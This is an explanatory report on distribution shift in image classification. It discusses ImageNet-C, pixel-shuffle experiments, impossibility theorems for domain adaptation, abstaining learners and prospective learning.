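# Learnable distribution shifts and the limits of image corruption in robustness benchmarks

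## Image corruptions, distribution shift and what a low score can mean

Image classification means assigning a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers train a neural network on a large set of labelled pictures, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. They then test it on pictures they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that receive the right label, and error is the share that do not. Two widely used datasets are CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which is far larger. The version of ImageNet that Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) used in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 evaluation images.

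Models are ordinarily tested on images from the same pool as their training images. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution, called the source, and the test distribution, called the target. For example, a network trained on sharp daylight photographs may have to label pictures taken at night with a dirty camera. One simple way to produce a shift is to apply a corruption, a fixed procedure such as adding noise or blur that degrades an image without changing its label. Robustness benchmarks corrupt test images and measure how accurately the model labels them. A low score can reflect a fault in the model, but the corruption may also have removed the information needed to identify the object, or the model may have lacked the training data it needed to cope.

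### How ImageNet-C is built

The best-known benchmark of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 types of corruption from four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
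- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the 50,000 images, or 3.75 million test pictures. Some of the procedures are randomized, so no two images get the same fog. The severities range, in the paper's words, "from negligible to pulverizing". The main score averages a network's error over all five, relative to that of AlexNet, an older network.

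Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y, where x is a clean image, y its label and f the classifier. The corrupted image c(x) keeps the clean image's label, so even if added fog completely hides a dog, only "dog" counts as correct.

The protocol also lets researchers train on clean ImageNet and other data of their choice, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it. They want to measure how networks handle unfamiliar corruptions, which people handle well. They supply four extra corruption types for tuning.

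ResNet-50, a widely used network, labels 76.1% of clean ImageNet validation images correctly. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the network's average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 39.2%. It is hard to say how much of that 37-point drop is due to the network.

### Covariate shift and changes in the labelling rule

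The distribution of labelled data can be written as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X), where P(X) describes how often each kind of input X occurs and P(Y | X) describes which label Y goes with it. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, so the images look different but the relationship between image and label holds. Schneider and colleagues apply this definition to ImageNet-C.

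The contrasting case is a change in P(Y | X) itself, known as concept shift or concept drift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) places it in domains whose classes depend on a frame of reference. A photograph of a "new phone" from 2010 would deserve another label today, with every pixel unchanged. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since P(Y | X) is exactly what a supervised model estimates. (The same work lists a further kind, label shift, in which the classes become more or less common while each class looks the same as before.)

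The distinction is less clear for heavy corruption than the definitions suggest. Checking whether the rule has changed means comparing the labels of the same input under source and target, so the input must occur in both. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definition of a rule change fails where the two sets of inputs do not overlap. Clean photographs almost never look like television static, so source data contain no rule for static that a corruption could preserve or break. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) repairs the definition by using optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the pairs are close overall, and comparing labels within each pair.

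The target task can also be infeasible under covariate shift. For example, the unchanged rule relating images to labels can assign a blank image a probability of one in a thousand for each of a thousand classes.

### Bayes error and chance level

The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could reach on a task, even with full knowledge of the distribution. Suppose a blurred picture is a wolf with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. The best possible classifier answers "wolf" and is wrong 30% of the time on such pictures. Averaging over all pictures gives

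Bayes error = 1 − E[max P(y | x)],

where the maximum runs over the labels y and the average E over the pictures x.

Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With K equally common classes it is 1/K, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Measured scores can fall slightly above or below it. For example, *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer* (2022) reports 9.06% for one mismatched model on CIFAR-10 and treats that as equivalent to random classification.

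A task is solvable if its Bayes error is well below the error of guessing. Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so nobody can compute the Bayes error directly. But it cannot exceed the error of any classifier, so one classifier with high accuracy on fresh test images is good evidence that the task is solvable. A classifier with low accuracy does not show that the task is unsolvable, because a better one may exist.

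Solvability assumes full knowledge, which no method has. A shift is learnable when some method can get close to the best possible accuracy from the data it is given, so the same shift can be learnable with one dataset but not with another.

### Three causes of a low score

A classifier can score near chance on corrupted images for three reasons: the label information is gone, the information is present but the supplied data are not enough to learn how to use it, or the information is learnable but the learner is weak. Only the third is a finding about the learner, because the other two would limit every competitor equally.

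A theorem in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) similarly separates the sources of epistemic error, the part of the error that better knowledge could remove. It bounds this error by terms for variability among tasks, restrictions of the model, scarcity of data and distribution shift. Of these, a benchmark of learners is meant to compare the restrictions of the model.

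Replacing every pixel in a test set with the same medium grey makes all the images identical. With K equally common classes, each label then has probability 1/K, so the Bayes error is 1 − 1/K, the error rate of random guessing. More training data or a better network would not help, and a human observer would do no better.

If the noise added to the frog picture is only faint, the shape and colour are still there and people have no trouble recognising it. A network can already learn what frogs look like from clean photographs, so errors here can be attributed to the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained several networks on clean ImageNet alone and tested them on the same noisy pictures. Over the five severities of Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error was 80% of AlexNet's, while the error of VGG-19, another convolutional network, was 89% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 had the same training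 data and test images, so the gap between them comes from the learners.

### A secret shuffle of the pixels

In the middle case, the information is present but unreadable. This happens when one secret, random rearrangement of pixel positions is applied to every picture. The result looks like white noise to people, but, as *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) observes, it contains the same information as the original. Anyone who knows the rearrangement can reverse it and run an ordinary classifier on the restored picture with the same error as before, so the shuffle doesn't change the Bayes error.

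Iijima and Kiya (2022), in *An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation*, did this on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on plain images, and it reached 90.46% accuracy. They then used a secret key to scramble the test images, shuffling the values inside each block of 4×4 pixels and inverting half of them, and rearranged the trained network's first layer with the same key. Accuracy on the scrambled images was again 90.46%. When they gave the rearranged network plain images, accuracy fell to 11.41%, close to the chance level of 10%. This is equivalent to running the original network on images scrambled by the reverse of the key.

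Clean images contain no information about which shuffle the key produces, so a method that has only those images has little basis for learning it. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), a colour block of 8×8 pixels holds 192 values, and the number of ways to order them has more than 350 digits. A network can still use whatever the shuffle leaves unchanged, such as the overall mix of colours, which is one reason scores in these experiments are often slightly above chance.

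A network can learn to classify shuffled images if it is trained on labelled examples of them. AprilPyone and Kiya trained a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images after shuffling the pixels within each 8×8 block, with a key setting the order. Its accuracy was 87.0% on test images shuffled with the same key and 15.0% with a wrong key. A network trained and tested on plain images reached 95.45%.

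Shuffling the whole image is harsher than shuffling small blocks, and the choice of network matters a great deal. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, and Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver*, trained and tested networks with the same whole-image shuffle applied to every image.

| Images | Network | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, shuffled images | Source |
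|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Convolutional | 99.5% | 98.2% | Ivan |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 94.3% | 89.6% | Ivan |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 88.9% | 57.3% | Ivan |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 59.3% | 59.3% | Ivan |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 39.4% | Jaegle and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Vision Transformer | 76.7% | 61.7% | Jaegle and colleagues |
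| ImageNet | Perceiver, learned positions | 70.9% | 70.9% | Jaegle and colleagues |

A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, scans an image with small filters that combine neighbouring pixels. After the shuffle, neighbouring pixels are unrelated, so the filters detect few useful patterns. A fully connected network links every pixel to every unit of its first layer, so its design doesn't depend on which pixels are adjacent. The Perceiver in the last row also has no built-in knowledge of the image grid and learns what each position means from the labelled data. ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer would probably have scored lower if Jaegle and colleagues had not attached each pixel's original coordinates to it before shuffling.

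ResNet-50's 39.4% on shuffled ImageNet images is a failure of the learner. The Perceiver reached 70.9% with less information, so a good part of the task is learnable from the labels supplied. More data of the same sort does not necessarily close the gap. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, trained two networks on 300 million images under one global shuffle and then tested them on ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by about 45% for their Mixer, which has no convolutional filters over neighbouring pixels, and by about 75% for a ResNet.

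A grid-free network also need not lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. Nguyen and colleagues trained a Transformer on single pixels with randomly initialised position embeddings. On reduced-size ImageNet pictures, their largest model reached 76.9% accuracy, slightly ahead of the 75.6% for a version using 2×2 patches. Applying the same pixel shuffle to every image would not change the single-pixel model's learning problem.

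The same gap between what is possible and what a network learns appears outside classification. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes a network trained to remove noise from 100,000 shuffled face images. The best possible denoiser does equally well on shuffled and normal faces, again because it can undo the shuffling, but the trained network did significantly worse on the shuffled ones.

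### What a method may be given

Since learnability depends on the data supplied, a benchmark score means little without a statement of what the method received. *Learning Compositional Transferability of Time Series for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) and *Generalized Incremental Learning under Concept Drift across Evolving Data Streams* (2025) sort the common settings along these lines:

- Nothing from the target. The method has source data only and must generalise to targets it has never met. The field calls this domain generalization, and it is the setting that ImageNet-C's protocol prescribes.
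- Unlabelled target images. In unsupervised domain adaptation the method has them alongside labelled source data, and in source-free adaptation it has only a trained model and the target images. Test-time adaptation updates the model on unlabelled test images as they arrive.
- A few target labels, for example a handful of labelled pictures per class.

A model trained with full target labels serves mainly as a reference point. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) treats its score as an upper bound, because training directly on the target data removes the shift.

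How well a network handles the secret shuffle depends on the target data available. With none, it stays near chance. With a few labelled images, it begins to recover. AprilPyone and Kiya retrained their 8×8-block network for a new key, and its accuracy was 12.6% with 100 labelled images, 33.1% with 500 and 40.2% with 1,000. These figures come from one retraining recipe, and a better method might achieve higher accuracy with 1,000 labels. Having only unlabelled shuffled images is an intermediate case. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so a large set of shuffled images contains traces of which positions used to be adjacent, though a method would have to be designed to look for them.

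Schneider and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, keeping its trained weights and varying only the number of unlabelled images available at once. The network normalises its internal signals using averages from clean training data. The researchers replaced these averages with ones from the corrupted images, or blended the two. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% without adaptation to 48.6% with batches of eight images and 50.7% with all 50,000 images of a given corruption and severity. At least 11 points of the 37-point drop caused by corruption could therefore be recovered without new labels.

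## Proofs that some shifts cannot be learned from the data given

Unlabelled test images helped ResNet-50 recover part of the accuracy it lost on ImageNet-C. For some shifts, no amount of unlabelled images or source data helps. Theorists prove this by constructing two target tasks in which the learner receives identical data but must give different answers.

### The two-worlds argument

Suppose a learner has source images labelled "cat" or "dog" and unlabelled target images. Some of the target images come from a region of the input space that contains no source images, so the learner has no labels there. Now consider two possible worlds that differ only in the true labels in this region. In world A every image there shows a cat, and in world B every image there shows a dog. The source images, their labels and the unlabelled target images are the same in both worlds, so the learner receives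 the same data and produces the same classifier.

Whatever that classifier answers for an image in the region, it is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on the region in A and B add up to 100% and so average 50%. If it answers "cat" for 80% of these images, it is wrong on 20% of them in A and on 80% in B. If 30% of target inputs fall in the region, then

error in A + error in B ≥ 0.30,

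so the error is at least 15% in one of the two worlds, even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the other 70% of inputs. More data of the same kind leaves the sum unchanged. With K labels and K worlds, one for each label, the average error on the region is 1 − 1/K. For ten classes, a region with 30% of the inputs then costs at least 27% error in some world.

Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, because the source has no labeling rule for these images. The Bayes error can be zero in both, because in each world every image has only one possible label. The target task is then solvable, but the shift cannot be learned from the data supplied.

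A corruption that preserves every label can cause the same difficulty. For example, the task might be to tell black squares from white squares, both equally common, and the corruption might replace the two shades with red and blue. Black could become red and white blue, or the reverse. Either way, half of the unlabelled test pictures are red and half are blue, so they don't show which replacement took place, though a single labelled test picture would.

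### An upper bound on target error

The two-worlds argument gives a lower limit on error. For an upper limit, theorists often use a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns domain adaptation, the problem of doing well on a target when all or most of the labels come from a source. Let H be the class of classifiers from which the learner chooses, for example all the settings of one network. For every classifier h in H,

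target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ.

The source error is the share of source inputs that h mislabels. Researchers can estimate it from labelled source images kept out of training.

The quantity d is a divergence between the two input distributions. Take two classifiers from H and find the inputs on which they disagree. These inputs make up some share of the source and some share of the target. The term ½ d is the largest gap between the two shares over all pairs of classifiers in H, so differences between source and target count only if they could affect a classifier in H. Researchers can estimate d without target labels by training a classifier to tell source images from target images, since a large divergence makes the two easy to separate. (The estimate adds a further term to the bound, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows.)

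The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. Measuring it requires target labels.

The proof compares h with the best shared classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. For example, if source error is 5%, ½ d is 10% and λ is 4%, target error is at most 19%.

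For strong corruption, the bound is often uninformative. A large class of networks probably contains two that agree on nearly all clean images and disagree on nearly all noisy ones. That makes ½ d close to 1 and raises the upper bound on target error to about 100%. A bound that high is compatible with any accuracy, so it doesn't show that learning fails. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, remarks that bounds of this kind apply to ordinary training on the source data, and so address the question "When is domain adaptation not needed?"

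A popular response is to shrink d by training a network to represent source and target similarly. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes how pushing the two distributions together can discard information that the label depends on. More of this information may be lost on the target than on the source, and nobody would notice without target labels.

### Covariate shift is not enough

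The bound requires both the divergence and λ to be small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined whether a cleverer algorithm could manage with only one of these conditions if covariate shift also held. The learner in their setting has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and its target error has to come close to that of the best classifier in H. They proved two negative results:

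- Covariate shift and a small divergence do not suffice.
- Covariate shift and a good shared classifier do not suffice.

In each case, Ben-David and colleagues construct a pair of input distributions for which every learner, at every sample size, has an error of at least one half with probability at least one half on some labelling of the target. By the earlier bound, a small divergence and a small λ together suffice, whether or not covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting.

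The construction for a small divergence uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points. The class H contains threshold rules, which assign 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two such rules disagree only on the interval between their cut-offs, and the numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one. So with 1,000 points of each kind, ½ d is at most 0.001.

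The source and target have no points in common, so covariate shift holds however the even points are labeled. They all have label 1 in world A and label 0 in world B. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its error rates on the even points in the two worlds add up to 100%. In world B, a classifier that always answers 0 is correct on both source and target, so λ is zero. In world A, every threshold rule does badly on either the odd or the even points, so λ is close to 1. The learner cannot measure λ because it cannot tell which world it is in.

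The other theorem requires a good shared classifier in both worlds. The source is now spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where the label is 0. All the target inputs lie between 0.99 and 1, in the gaps between the source points there. As before, the target labels are all 1 in world A and all 0 in world B. In A, the rule that always answers 1 has no target error and a source error of 2%. In B, the rule that answers 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it has no target error and a source error of 1%. Each world therefore has a good shared classifier, but the data aren't enough to determine which of the two rules it is. The divergence is large because the interval from 0.99 to 1 holds all of the target and only 1% of the source.

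A common remedy for covariate shift is reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Ben-David and colleagues analysed it on two tasks of this shape, with these results as the samples grow:

| Method | Target error in world A | Target error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the source | 100% | 0% |
| Training on the reweighted source | 0% | 100% |

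Ordinary training yields the cut-off at 0.97, which has the lowest source error. Reweighting concentrates on the source points above 0.99, which have label 1, so it predicts 1 for the whole target. Each method labels every target point correctly in one world and incorrectly in the other.

Strictly separating source and target points simplifies the examples but isn't essential. Ben-David and colleagues note that the same phenomena appear if every target point also has a very small probability under the source.

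### How much overlap is needed

More substantial overlap between the source and target helps. Ben-David's overview defines a weight ratio C, the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over all inputs. If C is above zero, target error is at most the source error divided by C. For example, if every input is at least a tenth as common in the source as in the target, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 10%, but a source error of 10% gives only the trivial bound of 100%. If part of the target is missing from the source, C is zero, and no source error above zero gives any guarantee.

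The guarantee also assumes that the learner can reach a very low source error. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner considered a learner that instead knows a very simple class containing a perfect classifier for the target. Even with covariate shift and a weight ratio of at least one half, the number of samples this learner needs can grow with the number of possible inputs, N. For an error of 10% and a failure probability of 10%, it needs at least √(0.6 N) source and target samples combined. If the possible inputs are all images of CIFAR-10's size, that number has about 3,700 digits.

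Training an image classifier doesn't take that many pictures. The theorem is about the hardest tasks its assumptions allow, and those assumptions leave out whatever makes photographs easier. Ben-David and Urner also found settings where most of the required samples can be unlabelled target inputs, and only the usual number of labelled source examples is needed. Unlabelled target data therefore provably help in some cases, though not with the squares that turn red and blue.

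### Learnability across several environments

ImageNet-C's protocol supplies no target images, so its learners must generalise from source data alone. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) defines learnability for this situation. The learner trains on data from several environments, such as photographs and drawings, and must do well across a larger set of environments that includes new ones. The definition concerns features, which are numbers computed from an image, such as its average redness.

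It relies on two measurements:

- The variation of a feature is the largest change in its distribution between two environments, comparing images with the same label.
- The informativeness of a feature is how far its distributions for different labels lie apart, taking the worst environment for each pair of labels and averaging over the pairs.

A problem is learnable if the variation of informative features across the training environments limits their variation everywhere. Formally, there must be an informativeness threshold δ and an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0 and no jump at zero, such that every feature at or above the threshold satisfies

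variation across all environments ≤ s(variation across training environments).

Ye and colleagues call s the expansion function. If s(x) = 2x, for example, a feature that varies by 0.05 in training can vary by at most 0.10 elsewhere. A steeper s makes the problem harder because it allows features to vary more outside the training data.

Their unlearnable case uses coloured pictures of the digits 0 and 1. In every training environment, the zeros have a red background and the ones a blue background. In the other environments, the colours are swapped. Colour is perfectly informative in training and each digit's background colour never varies there, so s(0) = 0 would require those colours to stay fixed in every environment, but they don't. The training data also leave open whether the task is to recognise digits or colours, so this is another pair of worlds.

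Ye and colleagues bound the loss in new environments for learnable problems. If the last layer of a network is linear, the extra loss in the worst environment is at most a constant times s(v), where v is the largest training variation among combinations of the network's features. They also prove a matching lower bound for suitable functions s. On some problems, the classifier with the lowest training loss at that level of variation has an extra loss proportional to s(v).

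To see whether expansion functions exist in practice, they measured about 2 million features from thousands of ResNet-50 models trained on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles. With no informativeness threshold, no expansion function existed, because some uninformative features barely varied in the training environments but varied greatly in others. With thresholds of 0.15 and above, they could draw one. This check needs data from the test environments, so a learner could not do it in advance. They also developed a rule for choosing among trained models that favours high validation accuracy and low variation. It raised average accuracy in unseen environments by 1.66, 1.00 and 0.63 percentage points on three benchmarks.

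The definition is extremely strict when applied to clean ImageNet. With only one training environment, there are no differences between environments to measure, so every feature has zero variation in training. To meet the definition, informative features would then have to keep exactly the same distribution under fog, blur and noise, which is very unlikely. A problem that fails the definition lacks this type of guarantee, but a model can still score far above chance on it, as ResNet-50 does on ImageNet-C after training only on clean ImageNet.

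### Weak and strong learnability

In *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) distinguish partial from full success. They consider a learner with a fixed number of examples from the target distribution, possibly none, and a growing number from elsewhere.

A problem is weakly learnable if some learner, given enough of the outside data, will almost certainly do better than it would with the target examples alone. It is strongly learnable if the learner's error can come as close as desired to the best possible error. Classical theory uses the word "weak" for doing slightly better than chance. Geisa and colleagues instead compare the learner with how it would do without the outside data, because its built-in assumptions may already put it above chance.

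When training and test data come from the same distribution, weak and strong learnability are equivalent. Under a shift, strong learnability implies weak learnability, but the reverse can fail, as the cat and dog example shows. Without labels, a learner guesses and has a 50% error. Source data can teach it the correct labels for 70% of target inputs, and guessing on the remaining 30% lowers its error to 15%. The source data help, but adding more cannot bring the error below 15% in both worlds.

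Geisa and colleagues measure the benefit of extra data by learning efficiency, which is the error without the extra data divided by the error with it. Here the ratio is 50/15, or about 3.3. A value below 1 means that the extra data made the learner worse. Two learners may reach the same accuracy with different efficiencies, for instance because one started with better built-in assumptions and the other made better use of the data, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which did which.

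ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C is evidence of weak learnability, because it shows that a network can learn something about corrupted photographs from clean ones. The score doesn't establish whether the shift is strongly learnable, meaning that clean photographs are enough to approach the best possible accuracy on corrupted ones.

### Learners that may decline to answer

The impossibility results assume that the learner must label every input. Some newer methods avoid them by letting the learner abstain.

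In PQ learning, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced, P is the source distribution and Q the target. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It then outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which it will answer. With high probability, the following sum must be at most a chosen ε:

share of source inputs declined + share of target inputs answered wrongly ≤ ε.

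The guarantee holds for any P and Q, provided that the labelling rule stays the same and belongs to a known class.

Suppose points on a line are positive inside some interval and negative outside it. The training data contain positive examples from 3 to 5 and negative examples below 1 and above 8. The interval's left end could be anywhere between 1 and 3, and its right end anywhere between 5 and 8. A learner that declines to answer in those two gaps can label every other point correctly.

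Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for such gaps automatically. It first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches the class for another that agrees with the first on the labelled training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It makes no prediction on inputs where the two disagree, and it repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

The unlabelled test inputs are essential to this guarantee. An adversary who finds a single input that the classifier gets wrong could fill the test set with copies of it. The input may look ordinary by itself, and only the number of copies in the test set is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on handwritten letters, as well as a natural shift in which they trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A simple variant of their algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it classified,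 and most of those it declined to classify were adversarial copies or capitals.

PQ learning comes at a price:

- **Refusals.** The share of target inputs declined is at most the share of source inputs declined plus the total variation distance between P and Q. That distance is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event, and it equals 1 when they don't overlap. For images that look nothing like the source, the learner may decline everything.
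- **Data.** With n examples, the guaranteed error shrinks like √(d/n), where d now stands for the complexity of the class, compared with d/n in ordinary learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d = 10 and n = 100,000 give 1% instead of 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable.
- **Computation.** Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, report that earlier algorithms needed impractical running times even for halfspaces, which divide the input space with one flat boundary. They give much faster algorithms, but only for particular training distributions such as the Gaussian.

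In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner accepts or rejects the whole test set instead of refusing individual inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) requires two properties, each with high probability. If the learner accepts the test set, its classifier must have an error of at most ε there. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must accept. It may reject under any other distribution, however small the shift.

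One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of the input coordinates. If the moments of the test inputs differ noticeably from those of the training distribution, the algorithm rejects the test inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign.

This algorithm is efficient for several simple classes when the training inputs are Gaussian or uniform. For some other classes, such as convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that any testable learner needs time exponential in the dimension, although faster methods exist for ordinary learning. When no rule in the class fits both source and target perfectly, the guaranteed error must also include a term proportional to λ. Goel and colleagues point out that the early algorithms could reject an entire test set because of a tiny shift. Their versions tolerate a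 total variation distance proportional to ε.

When a shift is unlearnable, both types of learner abstain instead of making unnoticed errors, but neither recovers the missing labels.

### Why real shifts can be easier

The two-worlds argument is convincing only if both worlds remain plausible given everything known about the task. Without this condition, it would overstate the error caused by faint random noise. Such noise turns almost every photograph into an image that the clean source practically never contains, so the unlabelled region would cover nearly the whole target. Averaged over all possible labellings of that region, the error with 1,000 classes would be about 99.9%, yet networks trained on clean photographs recognise many noisy ones. The calculation is correct, but it includes labellings in which every slightly noisy photograph of a frog is labelled as a truck. A benchmark that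 copies each label from the clean picture excludes those labellings.

One way to rule out absurd worlds is to assume that labels rarely change between nearby inputs. Ben-David's overview gives a guarantee for a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each target input the label of the closest source example. The guarantee also assumes covariate shift, enough source data wherever target inputs occur, and few inputs near the boundaries between classes. The part of the error bound that depends on the number m of source examples shrinks like m^(−1/(d+1)), where d is now the number of input dimensions. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so halving that part would take 2^3073 times as many examples. These assumptions make the shift learnable in principle, but distances between raw pixels give no useful guarantee.

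Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, apply a nearest-neighbour rule to features instead. They assume that the learner has a collection of feature maps, at least one of which keeps the source classes separate, places every target input near some source input, and brings source and target inputs close together only if they have the same best label. Source and target need not overlap in the original space, so bounds that depend on divergence or probability ratios would suggest that learning is hard or impossible.

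They illustrate the theory with points in a plane and two candidate maps, one keeping only the horizontal coordinate and the other only the vertical. The vertical coordinate is the right one. How easily the learner can discover this depends on the arrangement of the points:

- Source data are enough if the horizontal coordinate classifies the source poorly, because the learner can then discard it.
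- Unlabelled target data are needed if both coordinates classify the source well. The horizontal one puts some target points far from any source point, which exposes it as the wrong choice.
- Labelled target data are needed if both coordinates also place the target close to the source but imply different labels. A few labelled points then decide between them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove general versions of these statements. Source data alone guarantee success only if every map that classifies the source optimally also relates source and target correctly. Unlabelled target data weaken this requirement because they rule out maps that leave the target far from the source. If incompatible maps remain, the learner faces the two-worlds problem again and needs labels.

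The results hold for very large samples and require the collection to contain a suitable map, which cannot be confirmed from source data. But they explain how a model can succeed on images unlike any in its training set. A network whose features barely change under faint noise can classify a noisy picture of a frog as a frog, even though the noisy and clean pictures differ at every pixel.

### What the theorems imply for a benchmark

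None of these theorems shows that a particular benchmark is unlearnable. To show that, a designer has to describe a second world that is consistent with all the data the learner receives and with what is known about the task, but in which the correct answers are different. The red and blue squares meet this standard, but fog on a photograph of a dog does not, as long as the dog remains recognisable.

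A fixed benchmark also contains only one of the possible worlds. Suppose a designer tests two learners on squares in which black has become red. One learner associates red with black and scores 100%, while the other makes the opposite association and scores 0%. A larger test set would confirm the gap, but only because one learner's built-in guess matched the designer's choice. If the designer chose the replacement at random for each of many test sets, both learners would average 50%. Repeating a test with fresh random versions of the same corruption, such as new keys for shuffling pixels, therefore helps separate learning from a lucky assumption.

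Ambiguity in some of the test inputs lowers the highest average accuracy a method can reach. If two labels remain equally plausible for 30% of the inputs, the highest possible average accuracy over both worlds is 85%. A method that averages 80% can then improve by at most 5 points, rather than 20.

Benchmark designers need to state how they score refusals as well as what data a method may use. Plain accuracy counts every refusal as an error, so a PQ learner that correctly declines to label unfamiliar images would score no better on them than a model that labels them all wrong.

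If even one method reaches high accuracy using only the permitted data, and does so repeatedly on fresh versions of the corruption, that is good evidence that the shift can be learned to at least that accuracy.

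## Shifts that continue over time and whether they can be predicted

The impossibility theorems for source and target distributions describe a single change, but many real distributions keep changing. Fashions in portrait photography drift over decades, and pictures from a traffic camera darken every evening. A learner with data from earlier changes may be able to anticipate later ones.

*Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) illustrates this with two alternating classification tasks. No single rule separates the classes in both tasks, so a learner that sticks to one rule cannot bring its error close to zero, however much data it has. A learner that adapts quickly still needs at least one new example after every switch, while one that has learned the schedule needs none, because it can keep a rule for each task and swap them on time. The paper conjectures that task sequences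 fall into three classes: those that ordinary learning can handle, those that require a model of how the tasks change, and those that cannot be learned from any finite amount of data.

### A predictor for every future time

*Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same main title, developed the idea into a theory. The data come from a stochastic process, a random sequence in which the probabilities at each step may depend on the time and on earlier outcomes. At time t, the learner uses the labelled examples up to t to output a sequence of predictors h = (h₁, h₂, …), one for each time step. It must use these predictors from then on without further data.

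The future loss of h is its long-run average loss:

future loss = limit, as τ grows, of (1/τ) · Σ ℓ(s, h_s(x_s), y_s), summed over s = t+1, …, t+τ.

In the examples below, the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The prospective risk R_t(h) is the expected future loss given the data up to t. The prospective Bayes risk R*_t is the lowest risk possible with those data, even for someone who knows all the probabilities of the process. It can change with t because the latest observations may contain information about what comes next.

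De Silva and colleagues define two levels of success for a family of processes:

- The family is strongly learnable if some learner's risk gets within any chosen ε of the Bayes risk. For every δ > 0 there must be a time after which P[R_t(h) − R*_t < ε] ≥ 1 − δ, whichever process in the family produced the data.
- The family is weakly learnable if some learner beats chance by a fixed margin. With R⁰_t as the risk of a chance predictor, there must be an ε > 0 for which P[R⁰_t − R_t(h) > ε] ≥ 1 − δ from some time onwards.

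"Weak" has its classical meaning here, not the one that Geisa and colleagues give it.

### Two processes with the same 50% error

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to predict a label of 0 or 1 at each time step, with no image as input. The label is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. A predictor that ignores time and always answers 0 is wrong 20% of the time at odd steps and 80% at even steps, or 50% on average. Always answering 1 gives the same average. A predictor that answers 0 at odd times and 1 at even times is wrong 20% of the time, which is the Bayes risk.

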